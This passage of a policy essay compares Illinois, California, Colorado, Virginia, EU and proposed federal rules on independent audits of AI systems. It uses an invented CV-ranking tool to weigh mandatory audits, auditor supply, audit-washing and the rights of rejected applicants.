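A developer can satisfy the Act by following a federal law that the state agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's, covering catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reports. A federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify, though Congress could separately override state laws. In November 2026, Pritzker asked the incoming Democratic Congress for federal AI rules as part of a 200-point national agenda (Malevska, 2026, *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*).

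### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate auditors and leave developers free to do without them.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems can be designated "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. IVOs may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result of the assessment. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs for reasons such as misrepresentation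 or poor cybersecurity.

The law states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in its press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

An earlier version of the bill offered developers a much larger reward for volunteering. According to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators dropped the presumption and later a plan for a state commission on AI standards.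 Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition is not limited to frontier models, so it could include an audit of whether a hiring tool like B complies with California's discrimination rules.

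CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the requirements. An auditor cannot examine a system it helped design or run, or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Nobody on the audit may negotiate for a job at the company while the audit is under way. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job at the company for a year afterwards, but the final law does not. That makes it easier for an auditor to be lenient in the hope of a job later.

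AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to state what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. This is a useful rule that the Illinois Act lacks, since its report has to describe only what the auditor reviewed. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, not to the public.

Registration is also limited evidence of an auditor's quality. Auditors submit a description of their services, certifications and procedures but take no exam, and the register must state that a listing is not an endorsement. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the rules on independence and report contents, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

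### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The California bills became law soon after news of a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the incident made the public aware of the need for safeguards, but that state lawmakers had already started work before it. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones.

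Newsom referred to "recent incidents" when he signed the bills but named none in the statement quoted by StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The incident may have added urgency, but it did not start the legislation. By 1 July, SB 813 had passed the Senate 31 to 7 and reached an Assembly committee, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

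### Lighter duties elsewhere

California's main law on frontier developers is SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. Like the Illinois Act, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must disclose more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds SB 53, the Illinois Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act very close in scope and substance, apart from the audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three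 states.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to have independent outside evaluators test any model that poses systemic risks. They don't have to do this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Because the evaluators test the model itself, the code comes closer than the Illinois Act to assessing whether a model is dangerous.

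| | Main requirement | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | No audit required |
| California SB 813 | State sets criteria for expert auditors by 2028 | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029 | Sets rules for audits but requires none |
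| Virginia HB 797 | Study of how to license auditors | None yet |
| EU code of practice | Signatories assess and reduce systemic risks | Outside tests of some models, with exceptions |

### Whether there are enough auditors

An Illinois Act requires AI developers to hire auditors, who may be hard to find. The newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) objects that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". AI auditors have no settled equivalent of financial auditors' long-established standards for sufficient evidence, or of their qualifications, which take years to earn. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

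Supporters can reply that the profession won't develop until someone has to pay for audits. Audit firms have little reason to train specialists if they may never have customers, but the Illinois Act gave them almost 18 months' notice of when the first developers will need an auditor. The Transparency Coalition likewise sees the new state laws as a framework in which verification organisations can start up.

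New York City's hiring law partly supports this reply. Auditors appeared once employers needed them, but one produced an audit from random scores, so a deadline can create a supply of auditors without making them competent.

The size of the shortage also depends on how thorough the audits are. Suppose ten developers each need 12 people for three months. That equals 30 people working full-time for a year, which seems manageable even for a field with only a few hundred full-time specialists. If each developer instead needed 40 people all year, the audits would take 400, perhaps more than the whole field. (The figures for the developers and their audit teams are invented.) The shortage is less serious for basic compliance audits than for deep technical work, because accountants already know how to examine records and controls, which is most of what the Illinois audit requires. Some of the best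 specialists may also be unavailable because they own shares in a developer or used to work for one.

Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028. California has until the same day to publish its criteria for expert auditors, and its register may not open until a year later. Developers will therefore probably have to judge for themselves who is qualified to carry out the first audits.

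## Whether external audits should be mandatory

*Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people in and around the field of AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Of all the respondents, 95% thought the law should require audits, with 53% wanting this only for high-stakes systems and 42% for all systems. When asked to rank 13 possible reforms, they put mandatory audits first and a duty to tell people about automated decisions second.

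The survey shows close agreement among insiders, but some of them would gain work from a mandate. It also came out in 2022, before New York City began to enforce its hiring law, so respondents had seen little of how an AI audit mandate works in practice.

NTIA (2024), the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also called for independent audits of high-risk systems, in a report that drew on more than 1,400 public comments. In Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), the agency's head, Alan Davidson, gave the example of systems that directly affect users' physical safety or health. Axios (2024) described a wider category, systems that directly affect rights and safety. The difference matters for B, the CV-ranking tool, because it can affect applicants' rights but not their physical safety. NTIA could only make recommendations, and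 Congress has not made this one law.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed mandatory external audits in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). She argued that American businesses should hire more AI developers rather than more auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster to new risks.

### Why voluntary audits fall short

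Supporters of a mandate point out that the people a system harms, such as B's rejected applicants, usually cannot see the fault. This is a good reason for someone else to check the system, but a regulator with access to the records could do that instead of a hired auditor, as bank examiners do for some risks.

Voluntary audits also give a distorted picture of the market. Strict audits mostly attract the companies with the least to hide, while easy ones may attract those that most need to look trustworthy, as Edelman found with privacy seals. A legal duty should solve both problems by making every company take part, but in New York City employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the audits that appear are still partly self-selected. A mandate therefore needs a trigger that outsiders can check, such as a public register of the tools in use.

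The third argument is that companies have reasons to avoid investigating their own systems. In interviews for the 2022 survey, the researcher Meredith Whittaker said that company lawyers would block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm". An internal auditor at a social media company said that colleagues preferred not to investigate their data because they would then have to fix what they found.

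An invented example shows why this can be a rational choice. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B discriminates, and that repairs and lawsuits would cost the employer $500,000 if the fault came to light. An audit that was certain to find the fault would cost the employer $80,000 in fees plus an expected $100,000 in repairs and lawsuits. If the employer does not look, and outsiders have only a 5% chance of discovering the fault, its expected loss is:

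0.20 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $5,000

The employer saves $175,000 on average by not commissioning an audit. If every competitor had to commission the same audit, a careful employer would no longer be at a disadvantage. But the expected legal penalty of $100,000 would remain, so employers would still have a reason to look for a lenient auditor or claim an exemption. Removing that penalty would require another measure, such as giving employers credit in court for repairing a fault they found.

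### Costs, standards, trade secrets and conflicting rules

The auditors in the survey ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest barriers. A fixed fee weighs most heavily on small firms. An $80,000 audit costs $2 per applicant for an employer with 40,000 applicants a year, but $2,000 for an employer with 40. The small employer would also learn very little. If 12 of its 20 male applicants and 9 of its 20 female applicants advanced, chance could easily explain the gap.

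Lawmakers could exempt small employers and require the vendor to commission an audit of the product across all its customers. In the survey, 86% of respondents thought vendors and the organisations using their tools were both responsible for bias. A harder problem is that an audit requirement that covers only software may push employers back to relying on recruiters alone, whose decisions nobody audits.

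Opponents are right that audit standards are underdeveloped. Only 7% of the auditors surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools. Respondents were split on whether the law should define what an audit involves (47%) or only provide standards and guidelines (53%). Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, feared that a vague duty would attract disingenuous businesses, while Cathy O'Neil, who ran ORCAA, feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. New York City's law has had both problems. One audit was based on random scores, and the measure the law prescribes can miss gaps at an employer's actual cut-off.

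Financial auditing suggests that standards can develop after a mandate, though slowly. US securities law dates from 1933, and Congress was still tightening the rules for auditors in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Legislators who don't want to wait could start with duties auditors already know how to check, such as comparing interview rates, and leave out vaguer ones such as "fairness".

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to audits than to requiring companies to explain decisions to members of the public. An auditor can work under a confidentiality agreement, and an audit of B's interview rates does not require access to its code. A member of the public who receives an explanation may pass it on to anyone.

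Companies also complain about conflicting state rules. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-sponsored a federal audit bill, warns of a "patchwork" of state regulations. For hiring tools, current rules differ more often than they conflict. An employer has to pay to publish impact ratios in New York City, keep its test records for four years in California and send explanations to applicants in Colorado, but it can do all three. A common format for data and reports would remove some of the expense without weakening any state's law.

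### Audit-washing

A bad audit can be worse than none, because the company can get credit for being examined while the harm continues. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a policy paper that otherwise supports audits, uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that falsely assure people that a company is complying with norms and laws.

One of its examples comes from privacy settlements, in which the FTC often requires a company to obtain an outside assessment. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that passing these assessments had little to do with good privacy practices. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping law.

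According to the German Marshall Fund, an assessment is less rigorous than an audit because it compares a company with its own goals, not an outside standard. By that definition, much of Illinois's yearly "audit" is closer to an assessment, since frontier developers write the frameworks they have to follow.

Facebook's civil rights audit failed for a different reason. Nothing obliged the company, now called Meta, to act on the findings. It commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, led the work with Megan Cacace, a partner at Relman Colfax, the law firm that later tested Upstart's credit model. Their 89-page report of July 2020 described Facebook's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that the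 company would not make every change the auditors called for.

The audit concerned Facebook's policies more than its algorithms, but AI auditors have the same problem. In the 2022 survey, 80% of respondents had recommended changes to an AI system that the client did not make, and 65% said clients had not committed to fixing problems within a set time.

Audit-washing is therefore a strong objection to a law that merely requires companies to "get an audit". The FTC had required Google's assessment, and that requirement alone did not make it reliable. A mandate could increase audit-washing by creating many customers for the cheapest acceptable report. The objection is much weaker against a law that sets outside criteria and penalizes bad results.

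### What measurement leaves out

Some civil-society critics argue that even a good audit is not enough. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, said that Facebook's audit would be "a road map without a vehicle" unless the company acted on it. The journalist Casey Newton argued that Facebook could adopt every recommendation and still leave one person in charge of how 1.73 billion people communicated each day. An audit can improve how an organisation uses its power without addressing whether it should have that power. Opponents of police facial recognition make a similar argument for a ban.

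Audits also favour harms that are easy to measure. About three-quarters of the auditors surveyed tested accuracy and fairness statistically, but only about half checked whether people had a way to report harm. When interviewers asked about transgender and intersex people, pymetrics' chief science officer, Alex Vaughan, said that clients had no legal duty to check for effects on "very, very small" groups and that small samples were a real problem. People in such groups may have to show a disparity that no auditor has enough data to measure. An audit could also find equal interview rates for men and women but miss that B rejects both for career gaps unrelated to the job.

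These criticisms show that an audit cannot settle whether a use is acceptable, but they give no reason to think that leaving a permitted system unaudited would protect anyone. A legislature can ban the worst uses first and then require audits of the rest.

### How Colorado replaced self-assessment with individual rights

Colorado tried to regulate AI used in hiring, lending and other important decisions without requiring external audits. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers to assess and manage the risks of their own high-risk systems. Businesses criticised its broad risk-management duties and its impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

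The Act was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both challenged the Act in court. On 14 May, before any court had decided the case, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Because the Act's duties never applied, nobody knows whether they would have reduced discrimination.

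The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and several other matters, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. This is a much lower threshold than New York City's, so Colorado's law would probably still cover an employer that avoids the city's audit duty by giving B's score slightly less weight than another criterion.

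An employer that uses B must tell applicants so in advance. If B contributes to a rejection, the applicant has several further rights:

- Within 30 days, the employer must describe the decision and B's role in plain language.
- On request, it must provide B's name, version and developer, along with the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the vendor has supplied this information.
- The applicant can correct factual errors in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores.
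- The applicant can ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The human review could be a real safeguard, because the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the original evidence, and must not simply default to B's output. But an employer might argue that it cannot reasonably review thousands of rejections. The employer can also withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the applicant that it has done so.

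Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so applicants cannot sue under it, though they keep their rights under existing discrimination law. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests this is very little for a law covering so many decisions.

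The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. In response to the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply and complained that the state had not estimated the cost to businesses (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also start on 1 January but have a different scope.

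### What a rejected applicant can and cannot find out

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs in Denver, and B recommends 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's impact ratio is:

0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70

The employer accurately tells each of the 158 rejected women that B gave her a low score because she had less recent experience. None of them can tell from this explanation that women did worse as a group. If 20 of them ask for a human review and the reviewer reverses four decisions, 46 women advance and the ratio rises to 0.77. Those four women benefit, but another 14 would have to advance for women to match the men's rate.

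An audit could find the gap but would probably miss a mistake in a single application. If B misread one woman's degree as unfinished, correcting the error would change the women's rate by at most half a percentage point.

| Fault | What Colorado's rights can reveal | What an external audit can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| B recorded the wrong degree for one applicant | The error, if she asks for her data | Usually nothing, unless her CV is in the auditor's sample |
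| B recommends fewer women than men | Nothing, because each applicant sees only her own case | The gap, if the auditor has the results and applicants' sex |
| B misreads CVs with an unusual layout | One mistake, if a reviewer reads the original CV | The pattern, if the criteria cover it |
| The employer secretly uses B | Nothing | Nothing, because the employer would not commission an audit |

The two approaches would work better together. Of the auditors surveyed in 2022, 42% lacked necessary access to reports of harm made after a system's launch. Requests for human review would provide such reports. If reviewers reversed 30% of the women's rejections they examined but only 10% of the men's, an auditor would have good reason to look for a group disparity. Colorado requires employers to keep records showing that they complied with the law, but it does not require them to publish how often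 reviewers reverse decisions.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of 29 November 2026, the federal government had tried to override state AI laws mainly through executive action. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The National Governors Association's *In Summary* notes that this proposal would leave states some authority, including over generally applicable laws and their own use of AI. In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

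None of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states have continued to legislate. Federal pressure may still have an effect without a court victory, since Colorado rewrote its Act while the Justice Department was challenging it. Business opposition also played a part, so the lawsuit may not fully explain the change.

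In July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would go further for frontier developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to retain a federally licensed body to judge continuously whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This comes much closer than the Illinois audit to judging whether a model is safe.

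The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and it named the Illinois Act as a target. It would have left in place state rules for deployers and users, so New York City could still have required an audit of B.

On 19 November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would let more protective state laws survive. It could be hard to tell which law is more protective. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The July federal bill set the threshold at more than $50 million in revenue plus at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in spending would need an audit only under the Illinois law, while one with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would need one only under the federal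 bill.

Congress is unlikely to decide before the new year whether to make external audits mandatory. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In January the question passes to a House controlled by Democrats.

### What a useful mandate needs

Omaar would still prefer voluntary frameworks, but supporters of mandates and critics of weak audits want many of the same things from an audit law:

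- **Criteria that the company did not write.** The German Marshall Fund asks for clear audit standards, and NTIA (2024) wanted the federal government to help create guidelines for audits and auditors.
- **An independent auditor with enough access.** Facebook's auditors were independent enough to criticise the company, while 40% of the auditors surveyed in 2022 lacked the access they needed to a system's outputs or decisions.
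- **A duty that depends on risk.** NTIA and just over half of the survey's respondents would limit mandates to high-risk or high-stakes systems, which also spares many small firms.
- **Published results.** In the survey, 82% wanted mandatory disclosure, but they were almost evenly divided between key figures only and the full method, code and results.
- **Consequences.** NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* describes accountability as a chain that runs from information to independent evaluation and then to consequences, such as liability or regulation.

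Existing laws most often lack the last condition. A company that must publish a bad result but doesn't have to repair the system may accept the embarrassment and leave the system as it is.

### When a mandate is justified

Before requiring audits of a permitted use, a legislator can ask four questions.

| | Hiring | Credit | Police facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the people harmed detect the fault? | Rarely | Factual errors, but not group disparities | Rarely, because they may not know about the search |
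| Does an independent body with power over the outcome already look for it? | Usually only after a complaint or lawsuit | At banks, for bad default predictions; less reliably for discrimination | Not routinely |
| Can an auditor test a clear criterion? | Yes, interview rates at the real cut-off | Yes, approval rates and fairer alternative models | Yes, error rates at the threshold in use, and what officers did after a match |
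| Would a bad result lead to a repair? | Only if the law requires one | Sometimes, through a regulator or settlement | Only if the force must otherwise stop using the system |

Mandatory external audits are justified if the answers to the first two questions are mostly no and the answer to the third is yes. If the answer to the fourth is no, the law itself has to provide the consequence.

Under this test, external audits of hiring tools should be mandatory for large employers and for vendors with many customers. The audit should cover each large employer's own applicants. If it finds a serious disparity, an investigation should follow, and the tool should be repaired if it is at fault.

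A general audit mandate in credit would duplicate much of the work that banks and their examiners already do on default predictions. There is a good case for a narrower duty to test for discrimination, starting with lenders that are not routinely examined. The case for applying this duty to banks too becomes stronger if federal examiners stop looking for disparate impact.

Police should be allowed to use facial recognition only if the system has passed an audit. The audit should cover the force's own cameras, match threshold and watchlists as well as the algorithm. If a system fails, officers should not be allowed to keep using it while they wait for a replacement.
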